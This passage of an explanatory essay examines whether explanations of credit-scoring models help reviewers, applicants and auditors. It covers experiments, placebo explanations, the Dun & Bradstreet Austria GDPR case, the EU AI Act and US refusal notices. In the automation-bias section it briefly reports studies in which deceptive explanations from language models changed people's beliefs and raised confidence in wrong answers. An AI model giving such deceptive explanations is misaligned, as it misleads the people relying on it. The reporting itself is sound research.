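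The layout stayed the same, but the Shapley values came from eight formulations, which differ in how they fill in the inputs that the calculation treats as missing. The researchers fitted mixed-effects models, a form of regression that allows for differences between individual reviewers, and adjusted for dataset, case difficulty and reviewer experience. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

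| Formulation | Missing inputs filled with | Correct decisions | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | values from other cases, kept together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | values from other cases, drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
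| Conditional | values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | values that would change the outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | values from cases with chosen scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The figures for decisions and confidence compare each formulation with showing no explanation. The figures for clarity compare it with the average explanation, because reviewers had nothing to rate when they saw no explanation.

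No formulation reliably improved decisions. The odds ratios of 0.76 and 1.19 are both close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. If reviewers got 80% of cases right without an explanation, these ratios would correspond to 75% and 83%. The published standard error for the joint-marginal formulation gives a range of about 0.8 to 1.7 for its odds ratio, or 77% to 87% in the same example. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit, but it does not rule out a smaller one that would still be useful.

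Confidence rose, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues overstate the result when they write in their abstract that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". All eight ratios are above 1, but the text singles out only three formulations (mean, conditional and counterfactual). By the published standard errors, the filtered conditional formulation also just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, although it would not after correcting for testing eight formulations. The other four are not statistically significant.

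The joint-marginal formulation was the clearest, but it did not significantly raise reviewers' confidence. Reviewers tended to call the filtered conditional explanations confusing, yet they were, if anything, more confident with them than with no explanation.

Standard computational metrics did not predict these ratings. The filtered conditional formulation scored best on sparsity (concentrating the attribution on a few inputs) and on contrast between cases on opposite sides of the decision. The zero baseline scored best on deletion, a common faithfulness test. Reviewers found both confusing. Across individual cases, no metric was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

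This result counts against using such metrics to predict what people will like. It is only weak evidence about whether the metrics measure faithfulness, since a faithful account of a complicated model may well be confusing. Lower confidence could even be an improvement when the model is wrong. The most important comparison would be between the metrics and correct decisions, but accuracy varied so little between the formulations that there was little to predict.

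Five of the seven researchers list Feedzai as an employer, but this does not make the main finding suspect, because a company that sells explained risk scores has little to gain from reporting that explanations do not help. The choice of participants is a more serious limit. The abstract mentions "professional analysts", but only five of the 37 participants were professionals. Many of the rest knew machine learning or Shapley values well, and at most 38% reported knowing the subject of any given dataset. All 37 acted as reviewers deciding about someone else, so the results do not show how a person whose bank had blocked a card payment would interpret the same chart, or whether it would help that person contest the block.

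### What happens on average, and when explanations help

Other controlled experiments have mostly found similar results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation made better decisions than people who saw only the prediction, by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16, with 7,706 participants). If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would be a gain of 0.9 points.

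Even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The effect did not differ significantly between attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

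The choice of comparison matters far more. People given a prediction and an explanation did better by 0.52 than people with no AI support. A vendor could truthfully quote this figure as the benefit of "explainable AI", although most of it probably comes from the prediction. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had already found that AI predictions tended to improve accuracy, but they found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further.

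Haag left out studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one condition can affect the next. Feedzai's reviewers worked under several conditions, so the Feedzai result is separate evidence for the same conclusion.

Explanations can still help in particular settings even when the average benefit is small. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports one such benefit. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a good account of why results differ, based on a reanalysis of two earlier experiments. In the one on spotting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In the one on judging whether a text was positive or negative, people improved little, because the explanations contained hardly any useful information that they were not already using.

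This may also explain the Feedzai result. Reviewers could already see the score, the applicant's or customer's data and the distribution of each input, so a chart calculated from the same inputs may have told them little. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, finding out what they miss, and choosing explanations that supply it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) similarly aims explanations at the mistakes people are likely to make.

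Two features of the experiments may lower the measured benefit of explanations. People may hardly read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised by how little time many participants spent on the explanations. Participants also seldom learn whether they decided correctly. Among 74 studies of people working with AI, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found only ten that gave such feedback. Without it, a reviewer has little chance to learn which explanations signal a model error.

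Any skill people acquire may not last. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), participants did a task alone, then with AI help, then alone again. They improved equally while they had help, whether or not the AI explained its predictions, but in the final round they did no better than at the start.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues infer a risk of automation bias because reviewers were more confident with explanations but no more accurate. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because they did not report how often explanations led reviewers to agree with a mistaken score.

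Accuracy alone can conceal the problem. Suppose the small lender's staff review 100 cases, and its model is right about 80 of them.

| | Model right, staff agree | Model wrong, staff agree | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| Score and explanation | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The explanation leaves accuracy at 80%, but the staff now catch four of the model's errors instead of eight. An organisation that employs reviewers to catch errors can detect this drop only by reporting how often reviewers agree with the model separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

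Experiments that measured agreement directly suggest that seeing an AI's reasoning can make people defer to it too much. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew a relevant fact and knew that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when the reasoning was extensive. The reasoning could not take the missing fact into account, so it gave participants no grounds for setting that fact aside. A loan officer who knows that a card company misreported an applicant's utilisation would be in a similar position.

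Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Both groups with AI did better than the group working alone. The rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often, but the study found no improvement in decision quality over the recommendation alone. According to iStart, a trade publication, the rationale increased agreement with the AI most when the AI recommended rejection, and evaluators turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In lending, the equivalent error is wrongly refusing an applicant, which human reviewers are supposed to prevent.

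Training offers some protection against misleading explanations. Digital Health Insights describes a dermatology experiment in which deliberately poor explanations from a language model often made participants more confident in a wrong answer, though trained clinicians were much harder to persuade. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports that among 589 people without such expertise, deceptive explanations changed beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

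### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information. It is a hard test of any user rating, because a rating that rises as much for a placebo as for a real explanation is not evidence about the explanation's content.

The idea comes from Ellen Langer's 1978 experiment at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages, 60% of people agreed. When she added that she was in a rush, 94% did. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well, at 93%.

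In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested placebo explanations in a mock diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten got placebos, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

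The placebo group's median answer to all eight questions about trust and understanding was 4 on a five-point scale. The group with real explanations had a median of 4 on six of the questions and 5 on the other two. The group without explanations had medians from 1 to 4. Four people in each explanation group chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

The groups had only ten people each, so a difference of four people to none could be due to chance. The ratings also distinguished real explanations from placebos to some extent. For the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the medians were 3 with no explanation, 4 with a placebo and 5 with a real one. But although the placebo contained nothing that could help people understand how the data was processed, the group that read it felt they understood this as well as the group given real explanations.

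Without a placebo group, a rise in trust is hard to interpret. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that rules, pictures and text all increased trust over a baseline without explanations. This could mean that all three were informative, or that any explanation would have had the same effect. Simply believing that they are getting help can change people's judgements. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told people that an AI was adapting word puzzles to support them. No such AI existed, but people expected to do better, and they still held that expectation after finishing the puzzles.

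Placebo explanations do not always increase trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that weak explanations of an image classifier made people underestimate its accuracy. One likely reason is that anyone can see when a highlighted area misses the object in a picture. An applicant who is told that her "credit profile" led to a refusal cannot check the explanation in the same way.

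People's reported trust can also differ from how they act. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2023), 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw predictions from a fake AI that was right half the time. Half of them also saw plausible explanations unrelated to how the predictions were made. This group followed the predictions less often than the other half and rated the AI's performance lower, but reported trusting it more. Only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, so the size of this mismatch is uncertain.

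Before reporting that its reviewers find the explanations helpful, the small lender could cheaply run a placebo test. It would show reviewers the usual reasons for a random third of cases, a sentence such as "the applicant's details led to a score above our limit" for another third, and only the score for the rest. If reviewers rated the usual reasons and the placebo sentence equally clear, the ratings would be no evidence about the reasons. If they also caught the same share of the model's errors in all three groups, the lender would have no evidence that its explanations improved decisions.

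## Contesting or correcting a decision: what the affected person needs

Reviewers in such a test decide about other people, whereas the applicant already knows the outcome of her own case and wants to find out whether it is wrong and whether she can do anything about it. A decision is contestable to the extent that the person it affects can see which data the system used, find errors in them, argue against the reasoning, and learn what would have changed the result.

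Each of these requires different information. The small lender's applicant has a short history (H), high utilisation (U), a delinquency (D) and many inquiries (I). The attribution of her score gives her little of the information she needs.

| What she wants to do | What she needs | What the attribution tells her |
|---|---|---|
| See the data used | The entries in her file | The names of four inputs, without the figures behind them |
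| Find an error | The source of each entry, such as the balance a card company reported | Where to look first, with utilisation joint last |
| Argue against the reasoning | The cut-off, the joint effect of H and U, and the lender's grounds for both | The size of each contribution |
| Learn what would change the result | The lender's decisions on altered versions of her file | Nothing certain, because the values divide the score and not the refusal |

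An explanation can help with one of these tasks and be useless for another. If a lender's model used age, "you would have got the loan if you had been ten years older" wouldn't help an applicant qualify, but it would be excellent evidence for a discrimination complaint. Software that only looks for changes an applicant can make would leave this explanation out.

### The ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. CK took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her that information,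 according to the Court of Justice's later judgment in the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling CK anything more. It had already sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score, and that the company had broken the GDPR.

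That decision was final, but CK still got no explanation. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected her application on the ground that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
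- the formula that produced the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

The Vienna court had reason to doubt that it was, because the information the company had sent CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The statement about equal weighting is short and easy to understand, and it may describe a real calculation, but it fits a good score and a refusal equally well. The small lender could send the same sentence to all 1,000 of its monthly applicants.

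### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what "meaningful information" must contain. Scholars had long disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because the right appears in the law's introductory recitals and not in its articles, as *The explanation dialogues* recounts. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the right of access to information about automated decisions includes "a genuine right to an explanation".

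The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a way that lets her understand which of her data the software used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must meet it even when the calculation is complex. The explanation is meant to let people exercise their rights to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it.

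For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

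"Actually" is the most important word in the ruling because it makes faithfulness part of the right to an explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet did have a second, less favourable profile of CK, it must explain how it produced that profile and why the result differed from the one it sent her.

The ruling is weaker on how anyone could discover that an explanation is false. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation. The Court of Justice replied that people can check the accuracy of their data through the general right of access, and it did not adopt the expert's list. The comparison scores might have been CK's best check on the explanation, but they are other people's data, so an authority or court would have to see them first, and CK may depend on those officials to check the reasoning.

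A counterfactual could also fit the Court's suggestion without helping anyone. The small lender could print "We would have approved an applicant with none of these four defects" on every refusal, and it would be a true account of how different data would have changed the result. The Court said only that the national court *could* find such information sufficient, so a judge can still reject that sentence. A principled way to do so would be to require a minimal set of changes.

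Delay is a further obstacle. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's ruling. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the case, points out that the Court does not decide the dispute itself, so the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would go through this over a phone contract, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that an organisation's explanations are good. When 20 of the small lender's 200 refused applicants contest the decision, the other 180 may be satisfied or may have seen nothing they could object to.

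### The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by putting a person at the end. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person takes part. Its main requirement, quoted in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025), is for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A lender whose underwriters can override the model, as Earnest's could, would have to explain more than the model's score.

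The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, owes this explanation. Article 13 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and to supply instructions for use. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from agentliability-eu, explains that these instructions should contain what the deployer needs to construct an explanation, and that the provider does not answer requests from affected people. A lender that bought a model with poor instructions could therefore owe explanations it cannot give.

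Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation that postponed the requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Council of the EU, 2026). Article 13 is in Section 2, so providers of credit models do not have to comply with it until December 2027.

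The status of Article 86 is less clear. Read alone, it already applies, because it is in a later chapter, the amendment did not change it, and provisions without a special date have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classes credit models as high-risk, has been postponed.

The transitional rules also suggest that people cannot use the right yet. Under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, if a high-risk system is already in use when the high-risk chapter starts to apply, the Act binds its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. If a lender refuses an applicant in December 2026, she therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86, and in the EU she would have to use the GDPR.

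The same rule could exempt some private lenders for much longer. A lender with a model in service before December 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the model's design. How long the exemption lasts may depend largely on whether retraining the model on new data counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

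### Refusal notices in the United States

The US duty to give reasons for refusing credit is much older, dating from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. A lender that refuses credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit, must give the applicant the "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. This duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

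According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation requires more than accurate reasons. When a lender uses a credit score, the reasons must relate only to factors the lender actually scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can list "length of credit history" without adding that the history was too short, or that it mattered only because utilisation was also high.

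The notices help applicants find errors and shortcomings in their records. They are also meant to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. An accurate list of factors serves the second purpose fairly well, because a lender that had relied on an applicant's sex would have to say so or lie. The list is much less useful to an applicant who wants to correct her record, because it does not tell her which correction would matter.

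The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, also issued two circulars on these notices, in 2022 and 2023. In the first, it stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal of its guidance.

In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The duty to send notices remains, as do the official interpretation and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. The withdrawal of the circulars does not permit lenders to send less accurate notices, since the duty never came from the circulars.

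The 2026 rule may make accurate notices more important. Without the effects test, a discrimination claim under the regulation depends more on the lender's actual grounds for refusing someone, which the notice is supposed to state.

### A notice that sends her to the wrong entries

If the small lender ranks reasons by the procedure Nair and colleagues propose, a two-reason notice lists the applicant's delinquency and her inquiries. Correcting either one alone would leave her above the cut-off, at 6.5 or 7 points, but correcting her utilisation alone would bring her down to 5.5 and get her the loan. Because the notice omits utilisation, she has no reason to check whether the card company misreported it.

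Shanklin and colleagues describe this problem without specifying a cut-off, and the cut-off makes a large difference to what she should do.

| The lender refuses scores above | Corrections that reverse the refusal on their own |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 6 | H or U |
| 6.75 | H, U or D |
| 8 | Any of the four |

The model, the applicant and the notice are the same in every row. With a cut-off of 5, the notice is useful, because clearing both defects it names would change the decision, while correcting utilisation alone would not. With a cut-off of 6, following the notice would lead her to correct the wrong entries. She cannot tell which case applies to her unless the lender also tells her the cut-off or the effect of each correction.

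An affected person can also look for errors in her own records. In the United States, someone denied a loan because of her credit report can request a free copy and dispute its contents, and in Europe she can demand access to her data. These rights are valuable, but without a good notice that shows where to start looking, they mainly help people who already suspect a mistake or are willing to check every line.

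Ranking the defects by their individual effects would put H and U first, but Shanklin and colleagues' objection to such rankings still applies. If the small lender's model added its 4 points for H *or* U, instead of only for both together, the applicant would still score 9.5, but neither H nor U would have any individual effect. The notice would again list the delinquency and the inquiries, even though correcting H and U together would get her the loan.

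The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 in both models, but correcting utilisation alone reverses the refusal only in the first. A notice based on these values alone therefore cannot give the right advice in both cases.

Minimal sets of changes do show the difference between the two models. In the first model, the sets are U alone, H alone, or D and I together. In the second, they are H and U together, or D and I together. The small lender can find these sets by checking 16 profiles. A lender with forty inputs might find too many sets to print, so it would still have to choose which to tell her.

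A lender could measure how well its notices expose errors by planting some. It would take files that its model approves, add one false defect to each, and keep the files that the model now refuses. It would then count how often the notice names the false entry:

$$\text{error exposure} = \frac{\text{wrongful refusals whose notice names the false entry}}{\text{all wrongful refusals in the test}}$$

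For the small lender, one false defect can cause a refusal in eight ways. The table compares two-reason notices chosen by Shapley value with notices chosen by individual effect.

| Defects on file | False entries that could have caused the refusal | Named by Shapley value | Named by individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, U, D, I | H or U | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| H, U, D | H, U or D | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
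| H, U, I | H, U or I | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All three files | | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

A notice that named two of the recorded defects at random would expose five of the eight errors on average, so in this model the Shapley ranking does worse than chance. No two-reason notice can expose more than six. A notice that listed every entry in the file would score 100% on this measure, so the lender should report the score together with the number of reasons. The score also doesn't show whether an applicant who reads "high utilisation" would think to check the figure.

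Douglas, a biomedical ethicist at Monash University, argues that methods such as Shapley values and LIME only approximate a complex model's reasoning, so they are too unreliable for identifying or overturning unfair decisions. He would limit fully automated decisions to models that people can interpret directly.

The small lender's notice misleads the applicant even though the Shapley values are exact and the model is simple enough to work out by hand, so approximation is not the cause. A lender can also check a counterfactual for a model of any complexity by running the altered file through the model. Douglas's proposal would be more useful for challenging the reasoning behind a decision, because it is hard to dispute a rule that nobody can state. Robodebt's rule was unlawful, and its simplicity helped lawyers show why.

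Douglas would also stop organisations from automating predictions of what people will do, including whether they will repay a car loan. That would rule out most automated credit decisions, no matter how well the lender explained them.

### What legal experts said about SHAP and LORE

In *The explanation dialogues*, legal experts judged whether several common explanations would help a bank customer contest a refusal. The researchers contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts answered the questionnaire as if they were a bank's in-house legal consultant.

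The bank's model, a random forest trained on German credit data, had refused a loan. Every expert saw a global SHAP chart, which shows how much each input matters across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the refusal: a local SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual examples from a program called DiCE, and a pair of rules from a method called LORE, one behind the refusal and one that would lead to approval.

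| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Adequate for contesting the decision? | Adequate for checking that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided | Strongly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Equal numbers said no or were undecided | Opinions varied |

The experts had mixed views on local SHAP. One thought that customers would at least know "where to further inquire", and accepted that they could contest a decision without understanding the explanation. This carries a risk for the small lender's applicant, because her chart would lead her to inquire about the delinquency first. Other experts found the charts confusing, and one suggested that an average consumer would understand plain written text more easily.

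Opinions of LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible". All four experts complained that it did not make clear how changes other than the suggested one would affect the outcome. The small lender's rules have the same weakness, since {H, U, D} does not indicate {H, U, I}.

DiCE did somewhat better because customers can use its examples to check their data and see what to improve. One expert thought DiCE would make a customer happy but struggled to see how it could help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The objection is fair, because a few altered versions of one person's file usually cannot show how a lender treats different groups.

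These samples are far too small to rank the methods, especially with only four opinions on LORE. The more informative result is that most of the experts found that the explanations did not help them understand the decision or assess whether it was lawful, and some had trouble reading the charts. If specialists in this area of law struggle with an explanation, it is unlikely to work for most bank customers.

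The questionnaire included two customers whom the model had predicted to be high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly. The experts' answers hardly differed between the two. The researchers asked the experts for their opinions of the explanations, not to find errors, so the similar answers do not show that the experts missed the mistake.

The researchers also assumed that the bank gave its explanations voluntarily and truthfully, an assumption the Vienna court had reason to doubt in CK's case. The experts saw no conflict of interest between bank and customer in the questionnaires, but some did in the interviews, and one spoke of "conflicts in many dimensions".

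The experts' remarks about average consumers are predictions about people who did not take part. *The explanation dialogues* cites a survey by Keane and colleagues in which only 21% of counterfactual explanation methods had support from experiments with people. Even those experiments may not have involved anyone with a decision to contest. A more direct test would give people a refusal of their own to challenge, plant an error in the file, and count how many found it and made an objection that a reviewer could act on.

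*The explanation dialogues* also describes a project by Huynh and colleagues that comes closer to what such a person needs. Researchers and regulators drew up 13 categories of explanation for automated decisions and built a demonstration system for loans that covers eight of them in ordinary sentences. The system works from records of how the decision came about and includes information on how the lender collected the data. Someone with a misreported card balance would need that information, which SHAP, DiCE and LORE do not provide.

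### Whether the advice still works later

If the card company misreported the applicant's utilisation, the lender should correct the entry and rerun the model that refused her. If the entry was right and she spends a year paying down her cards before applying again, the lender will judge her new application with whatever model and cut-off it uses by then. The counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested describes how different data would have changed the original result, so it does not guarantee the outcome of a new application.

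Suppose the small lender tells the applicant that lower utilisation would have been enough. A year later she has paid down her cards, but the lender still counts her history as short, and the delinquency and inquiries remain on file. The old model would have given her 5.5 points, 0.5 below the cut-off. But the lender has since retrained the model, and a delinquency now adds 3.6 points instead of 3. She scores 6.1, and the lender refuses her again. If she had cleared the delinquency and the inquiries instead, she would have scored 4 under either model.

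The easiest change that would reverse a decision is often the least reliable. DiCE looks for examples that are as close as possible to the applicant's record but produce a different outcome, so following its advice may leave her barely past the approval threshold. If the model or lending policy then changes slightly, advice that was correct when she received it can become wrong.

Retraining experiments in credit give some reason for concern. Lin and Wang's 100 models differed only in their random seeds, yet some inputs moved by dozens of ranks. The advice may still work despite an unstable ranking, because two models can rank inputs differently and approve the same altered file.

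A lender can test the advice itself each time it retrains. It would take the changes that it recommended in past refusal letters, apply them to the applicants' files, and run the altered files through the new model with the current cut-off:

$$\text{durability} = \frac{\text{altered files that the new model approves}}{\text{altered files that the old model approved}}$$

This test can be run immediately, because nobody has to make the changes first. Letters advising applicants to clear every defect would pass at almost any lender, so the result means little without also measuring how much applicants would have to change. The test also leaves out anything else that happens while an applicant is making the changes, such as a new missed payment.

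If durability is low, the lender could recommend changes that leave a wider margin below the cut-off, though applicants would have to do more. It could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, such as a year. An applicant who did what her letter said within that year, and whose record had not otherwise worsened, would get the loan under the old model's 5.5 even though the new model gives her 6.1. The lender would take on a few borrowers whom it now considers slightly too risky, but applicants could act on its letters knowing their effort would count.

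## Whether an auditor can rely on it

An applicant who follows the advice in her letter has to trust that it describes the system that refused her, but an auditor, such as an internal reviewer, a regulator or a court's expert, can ask for the records and check. The auditor needs to establish four things before relying on an explanation.

| To establish | Evidence | What could otherwise go unnoticed |
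|---|---|---|
| It describes the model version that made the decision | A version number logged with each decision, and archived copies of the model, cut-off and fixed rules | The lender explains last year's refusal with this year's model |
| It uses the applicant's actual input | The logged entries and where each came from | The software explains a record that someone has since corrected |
| The declared method produced it | The settings, reference and random seed, and a rerun that gives the same values | Staff ran the software several times and kept one result |
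| It bears on the question asked | Source records, the legal basis or outcomes by group, depending on the question | An exact attribution answers a different question |

### Replaying old decisions

Suppose an auditor examines the small lender's applicant with a short history, high utilisation, a delinquency and many inquiries, whose logged score is 9.5. The lender regenerates her attribution with its retrained model, in which a delinquency adds 3.6 points instead of 3. Its values now add up to 10.1, so the auditor can see that the lender used the wrong version of the model.

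Other mix-ups are harder to spot. Suppose the lender archived the variant of its model that adds 4 points for H *or* U. This variant gives the applicant the same score and the same Shapley values. Replaying the lender's other refusals would not reveal the error, because everyone the lender's model refuses has both H and U, and the two models give such people identical scores. The auditor would find the error only by replaying certain approvals. For example, an applicant with U, D and I got his loan with a logged score of 5.5, but the archived model gives him 9.5. An auditor who checked only refusals, which are the obvious cases to ask for, would accept the wrong model.

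Replaying decisions requires a record of each one. *Pramana* (2026) proposes a way for automated agents to record and verify their claims. It notes that auditors of a black-box hiring tool must reconstruct each candidate's score from logs. Under its proposal, the system would store evidence for each candidate as it works. Such a record would help with the first three rows of the table, but the last row depends on what the auditor wants to know.

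*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) reports that EU guidance describes algorithmic auditing as testing that algorithms perform as intended and do not produce "discriminatory, erroneous or unjustified results". An auditor needs different evidence for each of these faults. The lender's log can show that the lender treated the applicant's utilisation as high, but only the card company's records can show whether it was. To check lawfulness, the auditor has to compare the rule with the statute. Replaying Robodebt's calculations would have reproduced its results exactly without revealing that the rule was unlawful.

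Testing for discrimination means comparing groups. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to the small lender, which refuses 125 of the women and 75 of the men. Every refusal letter could give accurate reasons without revealing that difference. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill et al., 2025) points out that even when a model uses gender directly, its contribution can differ from one applicant to the next, so a single attribution is poor evidence of discrimination. The auditor needs outcomes by group, and then query access to test whether changing particular inputs accounts for the gap. Training data can show whether the model learned from a skewed sample, and the auditor also needs it to reproduce attributions that use it as their reference.

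Courts have differed on how much access people can demand. Kirat and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which a federal judge found that Houston teachers could not exercise their right to due process without access to the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions of the algorithm that rated them. A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not require the release of the source code for COMPAS, which predicts reoffending. To replay a decision, an auditor would need the trained model and the logged input as well as the source code.

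### What a "yes" on a checklist leaves open

Many organisations assess themselves with a checklist before an auditor arrives. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI has only two questions about explanation. One is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" and the other is whether the organisation continuously surveys users about their understanding.

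Dun & Bradstreet could have answered yes to the first question after telling CK that it had given certain data "equal weighting". That answer would not show which model the explanation described, whether the explanation was true, or whether anyone could use it to find a mistake. The second question is better because it involves the people who receive the explanations, but placebo explanations can also make people feel they understand. An organisation could answer yes to both questions without having any of the evidence in the table above.

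Winikoff and colleagues propose a longer form. It covers whether source code and training data are available, whether assessors can reach the developers and trusted experts, and which questions the system can answer, such as "why not?" and "what if?". It also covers how reliably the explanations reflect the system's actual reasons, and what the developers did to ensure this.

That last item affects the assessment of some of the six systems they examined. ChatGPT, which recommended activities for travellers, answered a wide range of questions about its suggestions, but the researchers found no information on whether its answers reflected its actual reasons. A service robot's planning software could not explain itself automatically, but it kept a log of what it did and why, so its developers could construct reliable explanations by hand. The robot's log would be more useful to an auditor, even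 though ChatGPT would score higher on a count of available explanations.

The form offers two ways to judge reliability, and they can give different results. The assessor can check how the software generates its explanations and give a high rating to those that come directly from the model that makes the decisions. Or the assessor can look for two cases that had different outcomes even though they share every feature mentioned in the explanation of one of them. The small lender's Shapley values come directly from its model's scores, so they would rate highly under the first method. But a letter that names only the applicant's delinquency and inquiries fails the second, because the lender approved someone with the same delinquency and inquiries who had a longer history.

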